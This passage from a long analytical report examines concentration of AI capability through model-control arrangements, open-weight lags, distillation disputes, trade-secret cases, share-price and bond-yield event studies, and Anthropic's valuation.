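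| Voting controller | OpenAI Foundation | The trust for most directors; the founders for other general votes |
| Compute suppliers | Microsoft, Google and Amazon, among others | Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others |

OpenAI has only fairly recently begun using several suppliers. It arranged to use Google's cloud in 2025 and announced plans in February 2026 to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own chips, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft for its customers. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI in return. A supplier that could switch off a developer's only data centres would have considerable power over its models. Each supplier has less power when there are three large ones, although moving a large model between different kinds of chips takes time.

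The entries then have to record who can run the model, change it, withhold it and license it, as the definition of control requires. OpenAI can run and change its released models. Microsoft can run them too, and its rights to the weights and fine-tuning code suggest that it can also modify them for its own products. Microsoft can no longer stop OpenAI from licensing them to Amazon or Google, as it could for much of OpenAI's business before April 2026. OpenAI probably can't withdraw a model from Microsoft while the licence lasts, but it can keep a new one from Microsoft by not bringing it to market.

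Anthropic appears to hold all four powers over Claude, subject to whatever its unpublished contracts allow its partners to do. Its founders and the trust can influence how it uses those powers without holding any rights over the models.

None of the five entries would have captured the government directive of June 2026 that led Anthropic to disable two models, so the coder should add a note on any public authority that has restricted a model. The entries also need updating after every new contract or change in governance. A coder who updated them only each January would still list Microsoft as OpenAI's exclusive licensee.

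## Copying, open release and theft of models

A list of who holds a model's weights and who may use them will miss competitors that acquire much of the same capability in other ways. Some do their own research, while others use weights that a developer has released, train on another model's outputs, or steal the secrets behind it. How quickly competitors catch up determines how long the model's developer has a capability that others lack.

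### How far open-weight models trail

A developer that releases a model's weights permanently gives up much of its control. Anyone with a copy can run and modify the model, and the developer can't withdraw it. A government order like the one that led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026 would not affect copies on private machines.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To judge significance, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated every model's score. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with an older model if it scored higher in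 at least 5 per cent of these recalculations.

This test is lenient because an open-weight model can pass it even when it is probably the worse of the two. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag grew to six months.

At 14 to 15 ECI points a year, the recent pace of progress at the frontier, four months is worth about five points:

$$14 \times \tfrac{4}{12} \approx 4.7 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 15 \times \tfrac{4}{12} = 5.$$

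Yet Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. The lenient test probably explains most of the difference. A six-month lag would correspond to 7 to 7.5 points, which is within the interval. The 8-point figure is therefore a better measure of the gap's size than a conversion of the four-month figure.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, is a typical case. It scored 151.6, higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150) but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

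The true gap between open and closed models may be larger than Epoch AI estimates, because its estimate leaves out unreleased closed models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference could come from the testing, though, because people with private benchmarks often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

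### The lag on cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open-weight models lag in hacking ability. The strongest open-weight model in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. Given five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In these attacks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

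AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It gives the network attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. It also warns that the result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. These two closed models from April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI has seen.

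Later results suggest the lag on cyber tasks is nearer the top of AISI's range. AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's own cyber index. It also reported a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

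*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the shortest estimate of the lag between open and closed models. On a general index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60.

| Measure | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---:|
| General index, yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
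| ECI, not significantly worse, Epoch AI | Best on each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| ECI, higher score outright, Epoch AI | Best on each day, January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Cyber index, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | Leading open-weight models | About 7 months |

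None of these figures measures copying directly. An open-weight developer may have caught up by reading published research, developing its own ideas or training on a competitor's outputs, and the lag does not show which.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains a second model to produce similar ones. Companies often distill their own large models to make cheaper versions.

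In its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practised problems and received rewards for correct answers, brought its score on a mathematics competition to 47 per cent. Training it on R1's answers instead brought the score to about 73 per cent, not far below R1's own 80. A weaker model can therefore gain a great deal from a stronger one's outputs, at least on the kinds of problems those outputs cover.

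Whether competitors have done this without permission is disputed. In January 2025, as the success of DeepSeek's R1 was pushing down American technology shares, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. That September, in material published with the *Nature* version of its paper, DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from those models but accepted that web pages in its training data contained some text they had generated. OpenAI repeated its accusation to a committee of the US Congress in February 2026.

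The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three. The companies did not immediately respond to reporters. Only Anthropic can check the figures, and they don't measure how much any model improved as a result.

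In the prospectus for its share listing, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to a Barron's article republished by Mint. That would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33 billion Anthropic took in from January to September. The reporter, not Anthropic, says these customers probably include other AI laboratories training on Claude's answers.

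Customers can break the terms in ways other than distillation. Under Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, a company more than half owned by Chinese firms may not use Claude, wherever it operates. If such a company used Claude to write ordinary business software, its payments could count towards the 5 to 7 per cent even though it had distilled nothing. The estimate is therefore better read as an upper limit on the detected revenue from distillation.

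### Theft of secrets

The best-documented theft of AI secrets was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to his personal account, more than 1,000 according to a later indictment. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. In 2023 he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Zhisuan proposed in one document to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform.

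In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison for the theft. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The US government has since sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

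Ding was sentenced 40 months after the last upload, which is ten times the open-weight lag. A conviction may deter the next thief, but it comes far too late to protect a technical lead. The case is also weak evidence that theft spreads capability, because Ding took infrastructure plans rather than a trained model, and a company would still have needed thousands of chips to use them.

Companies have trouble even getting a case to trial. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that eight former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot, when they left to join OpenAI. Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft* reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim in February 2026 because xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the theft or that the employees used the information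 in their new jobs.

xAI tried again, concentrating on one engineer, Xuechen Li, and a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed the new version on June 15, this time permanently, so only a successful appeal could revive it. She held that asking a candidate about past work is not the same as inducing him to reveal secrets, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*. xAI is suing Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

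The ruling leaves open the possibility that secrets reached OpenAI. It shows how hard it is for a company to prove what happened inside a competitor. Patents on training methods are hard to enforce for the same reason.

Stolen weights would spread capability much faster than stolen plans, because the thief could run the model immediately. In 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta gave it to approved researchers. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that hackers, foreign states or its own staff could steal information about its models. However, stealing a model's weights would not give the thief the developer's later models.

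### Unsettled law on weights and outputs

Once a model's weights are public, they are no longer a trade secret, and the developer has to rely on copyright, patents or a contract.

No American court appears to have decided whether copyright protects a model's weights. American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and the Supreme Court ruled in a 1991 case about telephone directories that expense and effort are not enough. A training program calculates the weights, so there is a good argument that nobody wrote them. A developer could answer that its engineers shaped them through creative choices about the data and training.

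European courts have considered whether weights can contain a copy of someone else's work. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. Neither court decided whether a developer owns copyright in a model's weights.

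Whether copyright covers model weights affects how open-weight licences can be enforced. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5, for example, requires very large commercial users to display the model's name. If Moonshot has copyright in the weights, it could enforce that condition against anyone who copies them. If it doesn't, it would probably have to show that the user had agreed to a contract, which is harder when the weights have been passed on several times.

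OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. American courts disagree about how far such terms can go. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a contract restricting the use of telephone listings that copyright didn't protect, which helps OpenAI and Anthropic. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a district court held that federal copyright law overrode X's attempt to enforce its terms against a company that collected public posts. A laboratory accused of distillation could argue that a ban on training with outputs likewise creates a private version of copyright.

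Even a valid contract term binds only those who agreed to it. If a customer publishes a collection of Claude's answers and another company trains a model on it, Anthropic may have a claim against the customer but none against the company. Anthropic would also have to prove its losses, and collecting damages from a company in China could be difficult. DeepSeek avoided the issue with R1 by choosing a licence that expressly allows distillation.

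### Four months and twenty years

If a developer applied for a 20-year patent on the day it released a new model, and competitors matched the model's capability four months later, an analyst who treated the patent as evidence of an exclusive capability would be wrong for more than 19 years.

The comparison is a little unfair to patents, which protect a particular invention rather than a level of performance. A patented technique could remain valuable long after other companies find different ways to reach the same score. A company also keeps ownership of a closed model after others catch up. OpenAI still owns GPT-4, for example, but that no longer gives it a capability others lack.

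### What followers still lack

Copying and open release are a good reason to think ownership-based measures overstate concentration. Suppose only one developer has a model that can do a certain task in April, but by November anyone can download one that can. An analyst counting owners of the April model would get an HHI of 10,000 on both dates, even though anyone with suitable hardware could do the task by November. The downloaded model may also be cheaper to use. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

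Catching up also seems to take much less computing than leading. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored only two points lower. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Anthropic warns investors that customers may switch to open-source models, according to ANI's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*.

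The opposing case is stronger for control of the most advanced AI, because followers by definition don't have the newest models. A lead of a few months can matter a great deal in cybersecurity, where the first party to find a flaw can exploit or repair it before others know it exists. Customers also pay for the lead. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, while open-weight models were improving quickly.

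Followers usually also have less computing power, which they need as much to serve customers as to train models. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that, by the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Few companies that download a free model could run it at close to that scale.

Model weights and outputs do not include the methods that produced them. A company that distils Claude gets answers to its questions, but not Anthropic's training data, failed experiments or plans for the next model. If it depends on distillation, it will have to wait for each new Claude before it can improve.

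The leading open-weight models in 2026 came mainly from a few Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and any of them could stop releasing weights. Alibaba already offers Qwen3-Max only as a hosted service. Meta did the same with Muse Spark in April 2026, after years of letting people download its Llama models. If the other companies followed, the best downloadable model would stop improving and fall further and further behind the frontier.

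## Share-price reactions to new AI models

Share prices can reflect the arrival of a new model much sooner than patent records can. They may also reflect news about unlisted AI laboratories, because these laboratories have listed customers, suppliers and competitors. Researchers usually isolate the effect of such news with an event study, which compares a share's return around an event with the return expected without the event.

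### How an event study works

Kogan and colleagues used a simple event study for patents, subtracting the stock market's return from the owner's. A fuller version first estimates how the share normally moves with the market. The analyst takes about a year of daily returns, ending some weeks before the event so that the news doesn't affect the estimate, and fits the market model

$$R_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \beta_i R_{m,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t},$$

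where *R_i,t* is the return on share *i* on day *t* and *R_m,t* is the market's return. *β* measures how strongly the share moves with the market, *α* is its average return when the market is flat, and *ε* is everything else. The abnormal return (*AR*) on each day of the event window is the actual return minus the model's prediction, and the cumulative abnormal return (*CAR*) is the sum over the window:

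$$AR_{i,t} = R_{i,t} - (\hat\alpha_i + \hat\beta_i R_{m,t}), \qquad CAR_i = \sum_t AR_{i,t}.$$

The last step compares the sum with normal variation:

$$t = \frac{CAR_i}{\hat\sigma_i\sqrt{L}}.$$

Here *σ̂* is the standard deviation of *ε* in the earlier data and *L* is the number of days in the window. If the returns are roughly normal, a *t* above 2 or below −2 occurs by chance in about one in 20 windows.

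In an invented example, a software company's competitor releases a new AI model on day 0. The software company's *α* is 0.05 per cent, its *β* is 1.2 and its *σ̂* is 1.5 per cent.

| Invented example | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Day 0 | −0.50% | −0.55% | −4.55% | −4.00% |
| Day 1 | −1.00% | −1.15% | −3.15% | −2.00% |
| Day 2 | +0.50% | +0.65% | +1.15% | +0.50% |
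| Sum | | | | −5.50% |

Normal variation over three days is 1.5 × √3, or 2.6 per cent, so *t* is −2.1 and the fall is probably more than noise. An analyst worried about leaks might start the window earlier and extend it to 21 days. If nothing else happened to the company, the sum would still be −5.5 per cent, but normal variation would be 6.9 per cent and *t* only −0.8. A longer window captures leaks and slow reactions, but also more unrelated news.

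An event study measures how share prices respond to the part of the news that investors did not expect. If investors already saw an 80 per cent chance of a release that would cut a company's value by a tenth, the release itself would lower the share price by only about 2 per cent. A model that is exactly as good as investors expected should have no effect, however capable it is.

### DeepSeek and the fall in Nvidia's shares

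DeepSeek released its V3 model on December 26, 2024. According to its technical report, training V3 cost $5.576 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites estimates of about $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Nvidia's shares rose to a record on January 6, even though a cheap way to train good models should have worried its shareholders, since most frontier developers use its chips.

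DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on January 20, 2025, when American markets were closed for a holiday. Nvidia's shares had closed at about $138 on the previous trading day and were at $142.62 by January 24. On Monday, January 27, they fell almost 17 per cent to $118.51, according to California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*. The Edge Singapore puts the loss in market value at $589 billion, more than twice the previous record for one company in one day, which Nvidia also held.

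General market movements explain little of Nvidia's fall. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 1.5 per cent that day. Assuming a *β* of 2 for Nvidia, the market model predicts a fall of about 3 per cent, which leaves an abnormal return of about −14 per cent. This estimate understates the shock, because Nvidia made up roughly 7 per cent of the index and caused more than two-thirds of the index's fall.

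The result depends on the window, though. Nvidia's shares rose over the four trading days after R1's release. Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres for OpenAI, was also announced that week, which was good news for chip sellers. Taboga chose a window of January 24 to 27 because market commentators said that was when prices reacted. This is reasonable for describing the fall, but choosing the dates after seeing the prices makes any significance test too likely to find an effect.

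The delay suggests that investors were slow to absorb public information. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) notes that machine-learning specialists paid attention to R1 immediately. Wider public attention peaked a week later, when DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American download chart. The opposing view is that the week produced new information, so investors who waited for independent tests before believing DeepSeek's claims were not slow. Outsiders tried R1 and published their own analyses, and the downloads showed that people wanted to use it.

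That defence is more convincing for R1's abilities than for its cost. The training cost had been public for a month, and on January 27 it was still DeepSeek's own figure, which later analyses questioned. If investors sold because of that figure, they had no better reason to believe it than they had in December. Slow recognition therefore probably explains part of the delay.

Taboga attributes the size of the fall to investors expecting developers to need fewer chips, since R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science and cost about 27 times less per unit of text. Other possible explanations are that it was earnings season and that Nvidia's share price was already high because investors expected years of rapid growth. Some holders may also have sold because others were selling. The shares regained almost 9 per cent the next day, which suggests that investors had overreacted.

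By mid-June 2025 Nvidia's shares had returned to their January 24 level, despite falling further in the spring over American tariffs. Its revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Investors who sold because they expected demand for chips to fall were wrong, although their fear may have been reasonable at the time.

### Efficient markets and expected profits

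The best argument for using share prices to track AI capability comes from the theory of efficient markets, which holds that prices already reflect all public information. Anyone who spots an important technical advance before others can profit by trading on it, and that trading moves the price. On this view, the share-price reaction to a new model reflects traders' informed judgement of it and is available sooner than any benchmark result.

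Even if the theory is right, that judgement is about profits. The value of a company today is

$$V_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{E_0[\pi_t]}{(1+r)^t},$$

where *E₀[π_t]* is the profit that investors now expect it to make for its owners in year *t*, and *r* is the discount rate. A better model raises its developer's expected profits only if the developer can charge for it. It can lower the expected profits of competitors, or of a whole sector if customers come to expect the same service for much less money. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, makes a related point: companies that own the factories or distribution networks needed to sell a technology may capture profits that its developer does not.

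Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, is a good example. Kimi K3 came third on a general index of model performance, but unlike R1 it was not especially cheap. The table gives Taboga's figures for both releases. These are share-price changes, not adjusted for market movements.

| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
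| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | – | −35.1% |

Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, lost more than a third of its market value between July 15 and July 17, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as the best open-weight model. Market value was a poor measure of capability in this case, because Zhipu's fell while GLM-5.2's capabilities stayed the same, and Moonshot, whose capabilities had improved, had no listed shares.

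Taboga argues that the losses were smallest at companies with other ways to make money from AI. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open-weight models, but they can sell them through their own cloud services, shops or messaging apps. The losses fit this argument, but two days of prices can't prove it, because chip shares were already falling for other reasons, companies were reporting earnings, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again.

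Taboga also lists futures contracts, traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, that track the expected value of OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI contract fell by 5.0 per cent and the Anthropic contract by 1.8 per cent. So few people trade these contracts that the difference may not be meaningful.

### News about unlisted laboratories

An unlisted laboratory's progress can affect the share prices of companies that expect to gain or lose from it. For example, if investors think a new product will take a publisher's customers, they will sell the publisher's shares, and the fall in price is evidence that they take the product seriously. Two Anthropic releases had this effect in early 2026, when the company was unlisted.

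On Friday, January 30, Anthropic released plug-ins that adapted Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, to fields such as law, finance and marketing. The following Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell 15.83 per cent, their biggest one-day fall on record. Shares in the online legal service LegalZoom fell 19.68 per cent and a fund of software shares fell 5.69 per cent, according to CNN (2026). Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom shares each rose just over 1 per cent the next day.

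The plug-ins were probably not the only cause. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* reports that an index of software and services companies fell for six straight days, losing $830 billion, and the fall seems to have begun before the plug-ins came out. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) likewise describes Tuesday's losses as deepening an existing fall.

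The second case is clearer because the timing is more exact. At 1 p.m. on February 20, Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, a tool that searches software for weaknesses. Cybersecurity shares began to fall within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). Few other events could explain a fall so soon after the announcement. CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis* reports that shares in JFrog, which helps companies manage and secure software components, fell nearly 25 per cent that day.

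CrowdStrike, a large security company, closed nearly 8 per cent lower on the Friday and fell about another 11 per cent on the Monday, so a one-day window captures less than half of its loss. Longer windows, however, again include other news. For Palo Alto Networks, a window covering the whole week would include a poor earnings report, to which Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare* attributes part of the company's fall.

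Analysts disagreed about whether the falls made sense. Suresh (2026) reports in *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* that the bank Barclays called them "incongruent" and did not think the tool competed with any company it covered. Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* describes the reaction as both accurate and overdone, and JFrog's fall as the clearest signal. Forrester's view seems more convincing, because JFrog's business is closer to checking code than CrowdStrike's, which is mostly detecting attacks on computers and networks.

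Both episodes are poor evidence of a sudden change in capability. The plug-ins packaged Claude's existing abilities for particular professions, without a new underlying model. Claude Code Security was a limited preview that ran on a model Anthropic had already released. Investors may have recognised old capabilities only when they saw them in a product aimed at a particular industry, which would resemble their delayed reaction to DeepSeek's training costs.

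Trading in other companies can also reflect general excitement. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) includes a small event study of AI news in early 2026. Around one event on February 24, trading volume roughly doubled both at eight companies that provide older kinds of business service and at seven software and infrastructure companies included for comparison. Only part of this increase was accompanied by large price falls.

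Competitors' losses don't measure how much the laboratory gained. If an AI tool reduces a publisher's yearly profit by $100 million, the laboratory might earn $20 million of that while the publisher's former customers save the rest. The laboratory's customers may also gain if the tool helps them cut costs, so a rise in their share prices can be as informative as a fall in its competitors'.

News about an AI laboratory is hard to detect in the share prices of its listed shareholders, because those prices also reflect the shareholders' other businesses. In October 2025, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth $135 billion, while Microsoft as a whole was worth about $4 trillion. News that raised OpenAI's value by 10 per cent would have raised Microsoft's by about a third of 1 per cent, less than its shares move on many ordinary days.

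### Company values after ChatGPT

Researchers can get more reliable results by studying many companies at once. Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, asked which companies gained when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. They first assessed how far generative AI could do or assist with the tasks that make up each occupation. Mirova's *Generative AI and Firm Values*, an asset manager's summary, says that 14 per cent of the 19,265 tasks they analysed were directly exposed. A company's exposure is then the average for its workforce:

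$$E_f = \sum_o s_{f,o}\,E_o,$$

where *s_f,o* is the share of company *f*'s employees who work in occupation *o*, and *E_o* is that occupation's exposure. With invented numbers, a company that employs equal numbers of programmers (exposure 0.6) and drivers (0.1) scores 0.35.

Eisfeldt and colleagues formed a portfolio by buying shares in the most exposed companies and short-selling shares in the least exposed, which profits when those shares fall. Movements shared by all companies largely cancel out in such a portfolio. It earned 0.44 per cent a day in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, or about 4.5 per cent over ten trading days. Their later summary gives 5 per cent. UCLA Anderson Review reports 9 per cent over the first four months, so about half of the gain came in the first two weeks.

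The result is good evidence that investors quickly expected generative AI to benefit companies whose workers it could assist or replace. The effect was stronger among companies with valuable data, which fits that interpretation. The result is also consistent with the falls of 2026, because it concerns companies that could save on labour, whereas shares in Thomson Reuters and JFrog fell because AI might replace what they sell. Eisfeldt and colleagues also find that the workforce effect is separate from any effect of AI on companies' products.

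ChatGPT's release is a single event, and other news arrived in the same two weeks. On the day of the release, the chair of the Federal Reserve signalled slower increases in interest rates, and American shares rose about 3 per cent. If companies with many office workers are more sensitive to interest rates, part of the 0.44 per cent is unrelated to AI.

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) study many model releases. They measure a company's exposure by how closely its shares follow growth in the use of AI models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 models. Around releases by leading developers, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7 per cent over five days. After adjustment for size, profitability and other known influences on returns, the difference was 0.9 per cent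 and only weakly significant. The most exposed companies also outperformed by 0.34 per cent a week in weeks without a major release, so new models explain only part of their advantage.

Neither study can be used to rank developers. Eisfeldt and colleagues' portfolio would have earned the same return if another laboratory had released ChatGPT and investors had drawn the same conclusions about AI.

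### Bond yields around model releases

Government bonds offer a different test because their payments don't depend on any company's profits. In standard theory, people who expect to be much richer in future see less reason to save. People who fear that AI will kill them also see less reason to save. In both cases interest rates should rise. Leaving out uncertainty about growth, the real interest rate *r* is approximately

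$$r \approx \rho + p + \gamma g,$$

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *p* is the yearly probability of an event that makes savings worthless (such as human extinction or unlimited abundance), *g* is expected growth in consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Average yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

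The calculation was repeated 5,000 times on random trading days from the same years to test whether the result could be due to chance. With windows of 15 trading days on each side of a release, and a correction for testing many bonds, a result this strong would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. With 30 days on each side, it would occur 13 per cent of the time. The fall in yields is therefore fairly good evidence in the shorter window but weak evidence in the longer one.

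They also divided the releases by whether a public forecast on the website Metaculus of when general AI would arrive moved earlier or later afterwards. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases after which the forecast moved earlier. This makes coincidence less likely, although Metaculus forecasters may have been reacting to the same unrelated news as bond traders.

In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered expected yearly growth in consumption by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098. (The second figure is twice the first because they set *γ* at 2.) Both are large changes for a single release, and it would be odd for faster AI progress to make investors expect less growth. Other explanations that avoid this conclusion are that AI could enrich shareholders who save much of their gains, or raise tax revenue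 and so make government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an essay written with two finance researchers, also questions the pessimistic reading.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around those of open-weight models. If that result holds up, investors care about who can use a model as well as what it can do.

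Leaks may be one reason yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Some outsiders get early access, such as the testing organisation METR, which had a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But a few testers are unlikely to have moved one of the world's largest markets two weeks early, so rumours or unrelated news probably contributed.

Andrews and Farboodi found no clear reaction in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares. Good news about AI can raise some companies' expected profits and lower others', so an index may hardly move even when investors have learned a lot.

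The bond results cannot show which developer moved ahead, because competing developers sometimes release models within a day of each other. OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day in March 2023 that Anthropic released its first Claude. In November 2025, xAI released Grok 4.1 one day before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and no analysis of bond yields could reliably separate the reactions to the two models.

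## Anthropic's valuation, from private rounds to the stock exchange

Anthropic had no listed shares until November 2026, so nobody could run an event study on it before then. Outsiders had only the prices that investors paid in its funding rounds, which came months apart. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the Nasdaq, November 19, 2026. Both its models and its sales improved a great deal in that time, and the sequence of prices gives some idea of which mattered more to investors.

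### The private rounds

Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a post-money valuation of $183 billion (Anthropic, 2025). Two months later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and the valuation rose to around $350 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Anthropic raised another $30 billion at $380 billion in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In May it raised $65 billion at $965 billion, more than OpenAI's latest valuation of $852 billion (Fortune, 2026).

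Anyone can calculate a post-money valuation in two equivalent ways:

$$V_{\text{post}} = \frac{I}{f} = P \times N.$$

*I* is the new money, *f* is the fraction of the company that the new investors receive, *P* is the price of a new share, and *N* is the number of shares after the round, normally including those that options and similar rights would create. In May 2026 the new investors received 65/965, or about 6.7 per cent, of Anthropic. Subtracting the $65 billion of new money from the $965 billion valuation gives a pre-money valuation of $900 billion, the price investors put on the company before the round.

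The same subtraction for February gives $350 billion, which was Anthropic's valuation in November. Its revenue had grown quickly in between, and it had launched Claude Opus 4.6 the week before it announced the round. The investors may have agreed on the price some time earlier, in which case even a newly announced private valuation can be out of date.

### Revenue or capability

AI companies usually report run-rate revenue, an estimate of yearly revenue based on recent sales. Anthropic's passed $47 billion in May 2026, so its valuation was

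$$\frac{965}{47} \approx 20.5$$

times its run-rate revenue. According to the National Law Review (2026), Anthropic takes the usage fees from the past 28 days and multiplies them by 13, then adds its monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. This assumes that the latest sales will continue for a year. Anthropic's actual revenue in the twelve months to June 2026 was about $19.7 billion, and on that figure the multiple is 49.

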